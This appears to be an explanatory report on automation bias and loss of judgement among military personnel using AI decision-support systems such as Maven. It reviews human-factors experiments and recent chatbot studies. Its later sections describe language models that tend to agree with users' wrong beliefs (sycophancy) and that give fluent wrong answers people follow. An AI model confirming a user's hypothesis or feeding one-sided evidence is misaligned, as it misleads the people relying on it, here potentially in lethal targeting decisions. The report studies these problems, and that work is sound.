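# Training military personnel against automation bias and loss of judgement when they decide with AI

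## How AI advice enters a military decision

Armed forces increasingly make decisions with the help of AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and offer identifications, rankings or recommendations. A person may accept or reject this output and remains responsible for the decision. AI advice is any output of such a system that bears on the decision, from a label on a satellite image to a complete plan of attack. People may follow the advice when it is wrong, often because they give it more weight than its accuracy warrants (automation bias), or they may reject it when it is right. Over the years they may also lose the skill they need to tell good advice from bad. Official declarations and policy papers name training as a remedy, and anyone designing or evaluating a training programme needs to know where in a decision the advice comes in.

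*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists military uses of AI that include distinguishing friendly from enemy forces, routing units, allocating supplies and deciding who gets medical care first. Most military systems are still in development, according to the paper, but some are in the field. Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva combine battlefield sensor data and make recommendations based on it. Israel's Gospel and Lavender generated targeting recommendations in Gaza and searched databases of suspected combatants.

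### Advice and weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Decision-support software only offers advice, and US policy treats the two differently. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on the subject, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that it does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute this omission to a presumption that such software leaves human judgement intact.

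There is some reason to doubt that presumption. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, in War on the Rocks, points out that a fire-and-forget missile carries out a decision a human has already made. Automated air defences go further and complete an engagement without human intervention, but only in a narrow range of conditions and within parameters a human set in advance. Decision support changes how a person reaches the decision and leaves the weapon unchanged. Oddly, the directive covers a homing missile whose gunner picked the target but not the software that gave him targets to choose from.

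### The Maven Smart System

The American example is the Maven Smart System. Project Maven began in 2017 as a narrow experiment to help analysts search drone footage (Newsmax, *AI at War*, 2026). Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, has been the main contractor since. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps then refined the software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with live rounds. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of those exercises, Probasco (2024) classifies the software as an AI-based decision-support system.

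The Maven Smart System had about 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and above 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps opened it to every command, including the reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

Much of what the public knows about Maven's functions comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It draws on unpublished Palantir documents, Pentagon demonstrations and a book by the reporter Katrina Manson, so a fair part of the evidence comes from people who built or bought the system. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the system's performance in the 2026 war with Iran, Newsmax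 reports.

### One strike, from sensor to approval

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case in which enemy vehicles may be hiding at a certain site. Analysts ask an AI system to find and rank targets in the area. The system can use intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of the site, and posts by nearby civilians about unusual military traffic.

This sensor data first has to be brought together in one place. Maven puts it on a single map, which US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, was feeding from 179 sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. By his account, the software gathers the data and gives people more time to think. Analysts may not keep that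 time, however, because commanders can use it to take on more targets.

The next step is detection, in which computer-vision models scan satellite and drone feeds and draw a yellow box around each potential target. The analyst adds little at this step because there is too much imagery for people to search. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one person would need 85 years to look through a single day of its imagery. The analyst therefore looks at the boxes and probably never examines a vehicle without one. Later steps will not pick up that vehicle unless another source reveals it.

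Analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating Maven's label for what is in the box, according to CSIS, and Maven lets them do this quickly. Tech Brew reports that in US military testing as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures are second-hand, come without test conditions and predate the current models, so they are not a reliable guide to today's error rate. If Maven's accuracy is still close to that level, though, much of the accuracy of the final labels depends on the analysts who check them.

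The person also supplies context. Probasco reports that soldiers at Scarlet Dragon noticed an algorithm performing worse when the weather changed and took the problem to the developers. Language models now assist with identification too. A former chief technology officer for Maven told Manson that they can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Anthropic's Claude did this work until the Pentagon told its vendors to remove it over a contract dispute, so the model behind the advice can change without any visible change on the user's screen.

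At nomination, the vehicles are weighed against other targets for a place on a list. In the invented case, each entry has a rank, a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage (the expected harm to civilians and civilian property). The analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. Maven's recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the available aircraft and weapons, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this process once took eight or nine separate systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand.

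The software cannot determine whether the target is worth striking or what the list has left out. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about what people will do, for which accurate models do not exist. A flight time is the first kind and an enemy's intention is the second, but both may appear on one screen in the same typeface.

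Legal and collateral-damage review is a check on whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. In the invented case, the vehicles now prepare to move, and the analyst asks for new options that use only forces already on station. The available munition has a larger blast radius, so the system issues a new collateral estimate. The analyst, the authorising commander and a military lawyer then weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. It is hard to say how much of this Maven does. According to CSIS, it shows information about civilian populations in the same interface, but Palantir's list of six baseline capabilities, which is not exhaustive, does not include legal review.

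Maven passes the request up the chain of command for approval. Once commanders approve it, a user can order the strike from the same interface and then watch the effects on the sensor feeds. Kahn and colleagues report that information now reaches senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

### How much time there is

The published figures measure throughput, not how much time people have to think. An anonymous official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it five times faster again. GZERO Media (2026), also citing Manson, puts the system's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 after. Actual strikes have been fewer. CSIS counts more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, and Stanley spoke of 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

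At an even pace around the clock, 5,000 targets a day is one every 17 seconds, and 340 a day is one every four minutes or slightly more. These intervals are not the time an officer spends on a target, because many teams work in parallel and planners prepare some targets long before a war begins. The officials' figures don't include the time per officer, which a trainer would most like to know.

Probasco writes that at Scarlet Dragon, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the US military's cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. (Kahn and colleagues cite this as a hundredfold cut in time, but Probasco is comparing staff numbers.) Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. Probasco reports no exercise that reached this rate. If 20 people split the decisions equally and only one person reviewed each target, each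 person would have 72 seconds per decision. A cell a hundredth of the size presumably also has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

### Away from targeting

Maven's 100,000 users are unlikely all to be choosing targets, although targeting gets most of the attention. Edwards (2026) writes in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, and Stanley told Harper's conference audience that his own job was shifting towards supply chains. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, Terrill writes, and defence officials say that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Users can ask questions about documents they upload, and another tool helps staff handle requests to share intelligence with allies. Maven is also used in disaster relief, according to War Room (2026), the US Army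 War College's online journal.

These uses, which look harmless compared with an air strike, often include no step where a person approves the AI's output. If a summary leaves out a paragraph, nobody decides whether to accept the omission, and the commander who reads the summary plans without knowing about it.

### The terms of art

Researchers have names for the ways in which people go wrong with such advice, and for a few of the remedies.

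| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Giving automated advice more weight than its accuracy warrants, in place of one's own search for and weighing of information | An analyst knows that the software confuses cranes with rocket launchers, yet confirms "launcher" without opening the drone video |
| Error of commission | Acting on wrong automated advice | A battery fires on the crane |
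| Error of omission | Failing to act because the system gave no alert | A real launcher crosses the frame without a box around it and the analyst reports nothing |
| Complacency | Checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants | After a quiet month a watch officer checks one label in fifty, when the error rate calls for one in ten |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting automated advice that is more accurate than the alternative | A supply officer throws out a spare-parts forecast that has beaten his own guesses all year |
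| Appropriate reliance | Accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong | He accepts the forecast in normal weeks and rejects it when a new unit arrives that is missing from the data |
| Cognitive offloading | Handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself | A planner lets the software work out flight times |
| Deskilling | Loss of a skill a person once had, because a system now does the task | An imagery analyst can no longer tell two types of tank apart without the label |
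| Failure to acquire a skill | Never learning a task because a system did it from the start | A lieutenant who has only ever edited generated plans cannot write one when the network fails |
| Override | A decision to reject, change or stop what the system recommends | A commander halts a recommended strike after a report of families in the building |
| Seeded error | A wrong output placed deliberately in an exercise to see whether the trainee catches it | Exercise staff label a clinic as a headquarters and watch what the cell does |

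A wrong decision does not prove automation bias. If advice is right 95 times in 100 and there is no time to check it, following it may be the best policy available, even though it will produce an error of commission in the other five cases. Analysts can reasonably offload tasks such as counting trucks, but offloading becomes a failing when they hand over the judgement they were there to provide.

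### Approval without judgement

Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first, came round to it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little insight into why the system had flagged them. This is a second-hand account of one man's experience and doesn't show how common the habit is. The worry is widespread, however. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026). CSIS, by contrast, writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or quality of judgement, but it offers no measurement of this. Its claim relies on people validating the labels, a step much like the one the targeter was clicking through.

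Sources disagree about where the fault lies. Kahn and colleagues call automation bias "primarily a human factors and training issue", and attribute the resulting mistakes to human error unless an organisation's own procedures tell operators to follow recommendations without thinking. Rosen and Anderson-Samways hold that the system has already shaped the choice by the time a human formally authorises it. War on the Rocks goes further and argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and will have to redesign it. Better training should solve much of the problem on the first view, but on the other two, even a well-trained officer given a pre-sorted list and very little time may do little more than approve it.

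A log of approvals doesn't show whether an officer judged the AI's advice or simply accepted it. An officer who opened the video, questioned the label and thought about the building next door leaves the same entry as one who only pressed the button. Their results differ only when the advice is wrong, so when it is right, their superiors have no reason to ask which of them was using judgement.

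## Why people accept wrong advice and reject right advice

Long before armies had systems like Maven, psychologists were studying why people accept wrong advice from machines and reject right advice. They worked mostly with students, airline pilots and clinicians. The two errors have different causes, so training designers need to know which one their trainees make and check that correcting it doesn't cause the other.

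### The flight-simulator experiment

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known measurement of over-reliance. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in detail. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Their main job was to keep a symbol centred on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times over the whole session. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond, while the other half had to watch the map and gauges themselves.

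The experimenters told the students who had the aid that it could miss events or give faulty instructions, but that the map and gauges were always accurate. The aid then gave no prompt for six events, and for six others gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while those without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). The events were therefore easy enough to spot, and most of the errors of omission came from having the aid. (The report's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, but its own average implies 59.) Errors of commission were even more common, with aided students obeying an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent) and almost a quarter obeying all six. There is no comparison group for these errors because students without the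 aid had no instructions from it to obey.

Overall, students who had the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those who didn't. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review with a focus on healthcare, also reports that most research shows decision aids improve performance, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors that come with them. A commander who compared only the averages would rightly buy the aid, but he might never find out that his people now missed two in five of the events it didn't announce.

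Airline pilots have made the same mistake as students working for course credit, who have little reason to be careful. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. While preparing the pilots, the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators that would show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They could state the right rule, so they would all have passed a written test.

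### Why people stop checking

The students in the simulator obeyed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability, so thinking too highly of the machine is a poor explanation for their mistakes. The aid was 94 per cent reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, but the students who used it put both figures at about 82 per cent, which means they believed that roughly one instruction in five was wrong.

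People accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes effort. When advice is usually right, a person can follow it without looking at the gauges. Skitka and her co-authors, quoted in Aviation Today, wrote that "most people will take the road of least cognitive effort." People learn to take this shortcut because it works nearly every time.

People then spend the saved effort on something else. In the simulator, the aided students could spend it on the joystick, although they tracked the target no better than the others. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives an example from driving. In 2016 the then president of Tesla reported that, while using the company's Autopilot, he had driven past his exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". This happened even though he knew the product well and was supposed to be testing it.

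People may also hand some of their responsibility to the computer. People tend to work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and Skitka and her co-authors suggest that a computer can count as a member of the group. Their data give this some support. Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and more errors of commission (0.66). The more often students thought the aid gave bad instructions, the fewer errors of both kinds they made (−0.35 and −0.44). (Skitka's text describes this last result the other way round, but the negative signs in her table are clear.) A low opinion of the aid may have made students careful, but the cause could equally run in reverse, because the students who kept checking the gauges were the ones in a position to notice the bad instructions.

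A second person may not make up for any responsibility that people hand over to the machine. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which the co-pilot shared the job of monitoring, and the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds. Having two analysts look at the same recommended target may therefore add less protection than expected, at least if each can assume that the other, or the software, has checked it.

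### The attentional account

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined several of these explanations in a review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. Until then, researchers had mostly studied complacency in people who monitor machines and automation bias in people who take advice from them, and had treated the two as separate subjects. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two problems overlap and that both depend on how people distribute their attention.

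In one account of automation bias, a person has several tasks and not enough attention for all of them. He takes some attention away from the automated task because it seems to need little supervision. As long as the system works, nothing bad happens, and each uneventful hour makes him a little more willing to look away. If the system then fails to give an alert, he misses the event, which is an error of omission. If it gives wrong advice, he acts without the data that would have contradicted it, which is an error of commission. Noticing a failure draws his attention back, but by then he has already made the error. How quickly this happens depends on the person, the workload and the system's record.

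People can also look at contradicting data without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss experiments in which this happened to some participants, who called up all the readings they needed to refute the advice and followed it anyway. A supervisor who logs which windows analysts open would therefore notice an analyst who never played the drone video, but not one who played it while already certain that it showed a launcher.

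These two versions of the error need different remedies. An analyst who doesn't check the source may need more time, fewer other tasks or a rule that makes him open it. That rule won't help an analyst who already looks at the source but misses what contradicts the label. He needs to form his own view of the image before the label influences it, or have a reason to search for what the label gets wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, so a trainer can't tell from seniority alone which remedy an analyst needs.

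### Steady reliability

The attentional account predicts that people will check a reliable system less, because someone who hasn't found a mistake for a month has less reason to go on checking than someone who finds one every few minutes. The systematic review *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017) reports evidence for this. In a passage that Kahn and colleagues quote, Lyell and Coiera write that participants made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

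People often say that "the better the system, the more failures its users miss". This can mean that users miss a larger share of the system's errors or that they miss a larger number of them. If a system gives N pieces of advice, a fraction e of them is wrong, and the user misses a fraction m of the wrong ones, then N × e × m errors get through. In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 labels, 10 per cent are wrong, and the user misses a fifth of the errors, so 20 get through. If the software improves until only 2 per cent of labels are wrong, and the user relaxes and misses three-fifths of the errors, only 12 get through, although the share he misses has tripled. If the error rate had fallen only to 5 per cent, 30 would have got through. For the same number of labels, more errors get through after an improvement only if m grows by a larger factor than e shrinks, and a trainer can't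 know whether that has happened without measuring both.

Some of the relaxation is also sensible, since a lower error rate calls for less checking. How much less depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A spare-parts forecast may need almost no checking, but a list of buildings to bomb needs much more, even with the same software and the same error rate.

Comparing an aid that is constantly very accurate with one whose accuracy varies doesn't show whether high average accuracy or steadiness makes people careless, because the aids differ in both. If steadiness does, a mediocre system that errs at a steady rate could also make its users careless.

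A system's track record can mislead military users in two further ways. First, the record may belong to a different system. After a change of model, such as the removal of Claude from Maven, an analyst keeps the checking habits he formed over months with the old one. Second, users see only part of the record. Somebody may eventually discover that a label was wrong, but a vehicle the detector missed usually leaves no trace. Analysts will therefore tend to judge the detector by its false alarms and underestimate how many vehicles it misses.

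### How hard it is to check

In the simulator, a student could see that an instruction was wrong by glancing at a gauge. Most military advice takes longer to check. Lyell and Coiera use the term "verification complexity" for, roughly, how much mental work it takes to establish whether advice is right.

Lyell and Coiera's review found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis, where checking the advice was difficult. This challenges part of the attentional account, because the prevailing view among human-factors researchers was that automation bias needs several tasks competing for attention. Lyell and Coiera suggest that the common factor is cognitive load, which can come from competing tasks or from the check itself. If so, an intelligence officer with no other task could still over-rely on a recommendation if checking it means reading forty intercepts.

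This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Lyell and Coiera themselves describe the literature as fragmented and note that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group. A later experiment also went against the idea. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested participants with prescribing software that sometimes missed errors or raised false alerts, and varied task complexity and interruptions. Participants made both omission and commission errors, and acted on false alerts more than half of the time. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither complexity nor interruptions made a difference. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors.

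People may not look far into the evidence even when it is a few clicks away. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based personnel selection, recorded how long participants spent on successive levels of information. In one task, participants without special instructions spent an average of 234 seconds on the second level and 27 seconds on the third. The spread at the third level was larger than the average, which usually means that a few people looked properly and many hardly looked at all. The experiment doesn't establish how much checking would have been enough, but it suggests that people won't necessarily read evidence just because the system provides it.

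Advice from AI decision-support systems is harder to check when it is more complex. An analyst can check a box drawn on an image by looking at the image. To check a ranked list of targets, he has to open the sources behind each entry and consider what the list omits. An estimate of the enemy's intentions may be impossible to check before the decision, except by judging whether the reasoning holds up. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, which reviews evidence from medicine, reports that automation bias is especially pronounced in ambiguous or rare cases, under time pressure, and where the interface encourages people to accept advice by default. Commanders also most want help when a case is ambiguous and time is short.

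### Rejecting advice that is right

Machines often perform better than people, so people cannot protect themselves from wrong advice simply by trusting machines less. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites an analysis of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10 per cent on average. Yet many people and organisations prefer human forecasters. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) mentions a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, although the firms that did made fewer forecasting errors.

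Dietvorst and his co-authors suspected that seeing an algorithm make a mistake puts people off relying on it, and ran five experiments to test this. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and used data from real business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model using the same data made more accurate predictions than the participants.

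The experimenters divided the participants at random into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how its own forecasts turned out. Another saw how the model's forecasts turned out. A third saw both, and the control group had no practice. All participants then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on the next ten students, at one dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

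Participants who had seen the model at work were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human forecasts. The proposed explanation is that even a good algorithm makes some mistakes, and people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

Vanity could explain some of this, because participants in the first experiment were choosing between the model and themselves. But it can't be the full explanation, because the result was the same in the fourth experiment, where participants chose between the model and another, anonymous participant. Two of the other experiments recruited 1,446 people online and asked them for the ranks of US states instead of students' success. With five experiments and more than 2,300 participants, the effect seems reliable for forecasts of this type.

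It is less clear how far this finding applies to a targeting cell. The participants had to commit to one source for all ten forecasts, whereas an analyst can accept one label and reject the next. They were also amateurs at the task, and the little evidence on experts is discouraging. Dietvorst and colleagues mention a 1986 study in which people with more expertise relied less on algorithmic forecasts and did worse as a result. An experienced officer who has seen the software confuse a crane with a launcher may distrust it both because of that expertise and because of the remembered error.

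Distrust of advice counts as aversion only if the advice is better than the alternative. According to second-hand figures from 2024, analysts were much more accurate than the Maven software. If those figures are correct, an analyst who trusted his own eyes over the software was right to do so. Before trying to correct an analyst's scepticism, a trainer needs to know how accurate the analyst and the software currently are on the kind of image the analyst sees.

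### Two failures, not one

More suspicion of computers would not have helped in the military example of aversion, the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the USS Vincennes in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own, which was wrong.

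Kahn and colleagues write that someone with a strong automation bias will show little aversion, but someone without the bias is not necessarily averse and may just be using the system properly. They therefore argue against treating the two failures as opposite ends of one scale, with the right amount of trust somewhere in the middle.

The arithmetic supports them. Take 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong, and three imaginary officers.

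| How the officer decides | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95 per cent of everything | 95 | 45 | 140 |
| Has become suspicious and accepts 70 per cent of everything | 70 | 270 | 340 |
| Checks, and accepts 95 per cent of the right advice and 50 per cent of the wrong | 50 | 45 | 95 |

The suspicious officer has less automation bias than the first officer, and he would be counted as a success if a course measured only how often trainees accept wrong advice. But he has also rejected 225 more pieces of good advice. The officer who checks has roughly halved his acceptance of wrong advice, and he rejects right advice as often as before. He has learned to tell right advice from wrong, while the suspicious officer has only learned to reject advice more often. The totals count every error equally, but a commander may reasonably weigh them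 differently. If accepting wrong advice means bombing a family and rejecting right advice means taking a second look at a truck, the suspicious officer could be the better one to have. The commander should make that choice with the counts for both kinds of error in front of him.

The simulator students showed signs of both problems. They rated the aid as less reliable than it was, much as people do after seeing an algorithm err, yet they obeyed most of its wrong instructions. Their low opinion of the aid did not make them look at the gauges. A survey of how far soldiers trust a system could therefore be falsely reassuring, because soldiers who report little trust may still accept nearly everything it recommends.

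### Older automation and current AI

Most of this evidence is older than the systems armies are now buying. The simulator aid of the 1990s followed a script. Parasuraman and Manzey's review appeared in 2010, and the experiments in Lyell and Coiera's review predate the general use of language models. The algorithm in Dietvorst's experiments was a statistical model built on the same application data participants saw.

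Researchers have since seen people follow wrong advice from newer systems too, chiefly in medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong. *Black Box Warning* cites radiologists who misread mammograms after a purported AI program suggested the wrong classification. That experiment shows how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI, which is slightly different from how they respond to a real system with its own pattern of mistakes.

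The rates at which people accept wrong advice vary too much between studies to apply one to a military programme. Students in the simulator obeyed 65 per cent of wrong instructions. In another study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted a wrong automated reading of an electrocardiogram in a quarter of cases. The tasks, the people and the difficulty of checking all differed, so a unit that wants to know its own rate will have to measure it.

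Applying the other effects to current AI requires more extrapolation, because the reviews and experiments on steady reliability and on loss of confidence after a visible mistake used older automation or simple formulas. There is no strong reason to think that people have changed, but Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now tend to be plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures. If users don't notice these errors, they have less reason to turn against the system or to start checking it. Over-reliance may therefore now be the more common failure, though this would need to be tested in any particular unit.

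People may not notice when using AI has made their judgement worse. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, the rise in confidence was unjustified.

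## What changes when the adviser is a language model

The aid in the flight simulator could only announce an event or give an instruction. A language model can also give reasons for its advice, answer objections and write up the result as a finished report. According to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*, the Pentagon says more than 1.3 million of its personnel have used GenAI.mil, its platform for generative AI. That is more than ten times the number who use Maven.

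A clear and confident explanation from a person is usually some evidence that he knows the subject. That inference is unsafe with a language model, which can write just as clearly when it is wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, warns that people can mistake fluent language for accuracy or expertise.

Language models also tend to agree with the user, so an officer who asks whether a convoy is carrying ammunition may get a list of reasons to think so. If he then asks for a first draft, it comes with a structure and a main conclusion, and he may correct the details without questioning either. A false sentence in a summary looks like the true ones around it, and the evidence needed to check it is in another document.

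Two studies from early 2026 measured parts of this. Both used civilians.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton business school, ran three experiments with 1,372 people recruited through a university laboratory and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

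Participants had to solve seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

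The last figure covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. It is equivalent to about 42 per cent of all the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer ready. Some of those people would have made the same mistake without help, since the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of first. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm, and it is still large.

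The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77.0 per cent on average, against 65.3 per cent for those who worked alone, although about half of its answers were wrong. Getting more wrong answers did not significantly lower their confidence. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle, and it was about as high when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. (The ratings still had some value, because people were more often correct when they felt surer.)

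Asking people about their experience may not reveal a loss of judgement either. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) studied software-engineering students, almost all of whom reported that AI had helped their teams reach their goals or save time. The surveys were poor at detecting when students had given up their own judgement, and focus groups were better.

Shaw and Nave regard cognitive surrender as broader than automation bias, because the person stops deliberating altogether. Their experiments measured only whether people gave the chatbot's wrong answer as their own, which is an error of commission. Someone who thought hard and found the explanation convincing would count the same as someone who copied the answer. The experiments also didn't compare fluent explanations with clumsy ones, or with none, so they show that people follow a chatbot's wrong answers but not that fluency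 is the reason. Defense One (2026) tells its military readers that users rely on the AI "even when they know it's wrong", which the experiments do not show.

People who reported more trust in AI followed more of its wrong answers. In the flight simulator, by contrast, students had a low opinion of the aid and followed its advice anyway. A trust survey might help a trainer guess who is most at risk, but participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have affected their responses.

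### Time limits, rewards and feedback

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had as long as they liked. The time limit made people worse at the puzzles. On one they had to solve without the chatbot, 32.6 per cent of those with the limit answered correctly, compared with 46.9 per cent of those with unlimited time.

The time limit did not clearly make people more likely to accept wrong advice. They followed 72.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers with the limit and 74.6 per cent without it. However, an analysis pooling all three experiments found that when people under time pressure consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they rejected it and found the right one in only 6.2 per cent of cases, about 12 percentage points fewer than otherwise. Their odds of following the wrong answer rather than correcting it were about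 three times as high, but the margin of error runs from almost no difference to a tenfold one. Some people under time pressure also rejected the chatbot's wrong answer but gave another wrong answer. A hurried analyst could likewise be right to doubt a label but replace it with another wrong one.

The third experiment, with 450 people, is more encouraging. About half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group that had neither money nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2 per cent against 87.6), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

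The group with rewards and feedback still followed more than half of the wrong answers. They also did much better on the puzzle without the chatbot (64.2 per cent against 42.4), so part of the improvement probably came from better or more careful reasoning in general. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points in this group and about 12 in the other. These baselines rest on a single puzzle per person, so the difference between the groups may not mean much, but the results give no sign that motivated people are immune to wrong advice.

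Shaw and Nave tested the money and the feedback only together, so a trainer can't tell which helped. Feedback would be easier than money to use in an exercise, where the staff know the right answers. On operations, an analyst may wait weeks to find out whether a vehicle was a launcher, or never find out. The experiment did not test whether people kept checking once the feedback stopped.

The chatbot in these experiments was also wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would accept. With a more reliable system, people might follow a larger share of its wrong answers.

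### Agreement with the user's own hypothesis

A chatbot can also mislead people without giving them any false information. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to give answers that fit what the user already believes. They cite earlier tests of seven model families, in which the models agreed 63.7 per cent of the time on average when a user simply stated a wrong opinion.

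The two Princeton researchers recruited 557 people on Prolific to play a game in which they had to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sets, one at a time, and they guessed and rated again after each. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" will feel more certain after seeing 8-10-12, although the guess is wrong, but will have to reconsider after seeing 2-8-14.

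Different groups had chatbots with different instructions. These are the results for four of them:

| How the chatbot chose the next numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its ordinary behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

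The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. Hardly anyone who used either found the rule, yet on average people became more confident in their answers. A fifth group used a chatbot told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, and 11.8 per cent of them found the rule. Flattery therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem, and an analyst who turns off the compliments may still get a one-sided selection of evidence.

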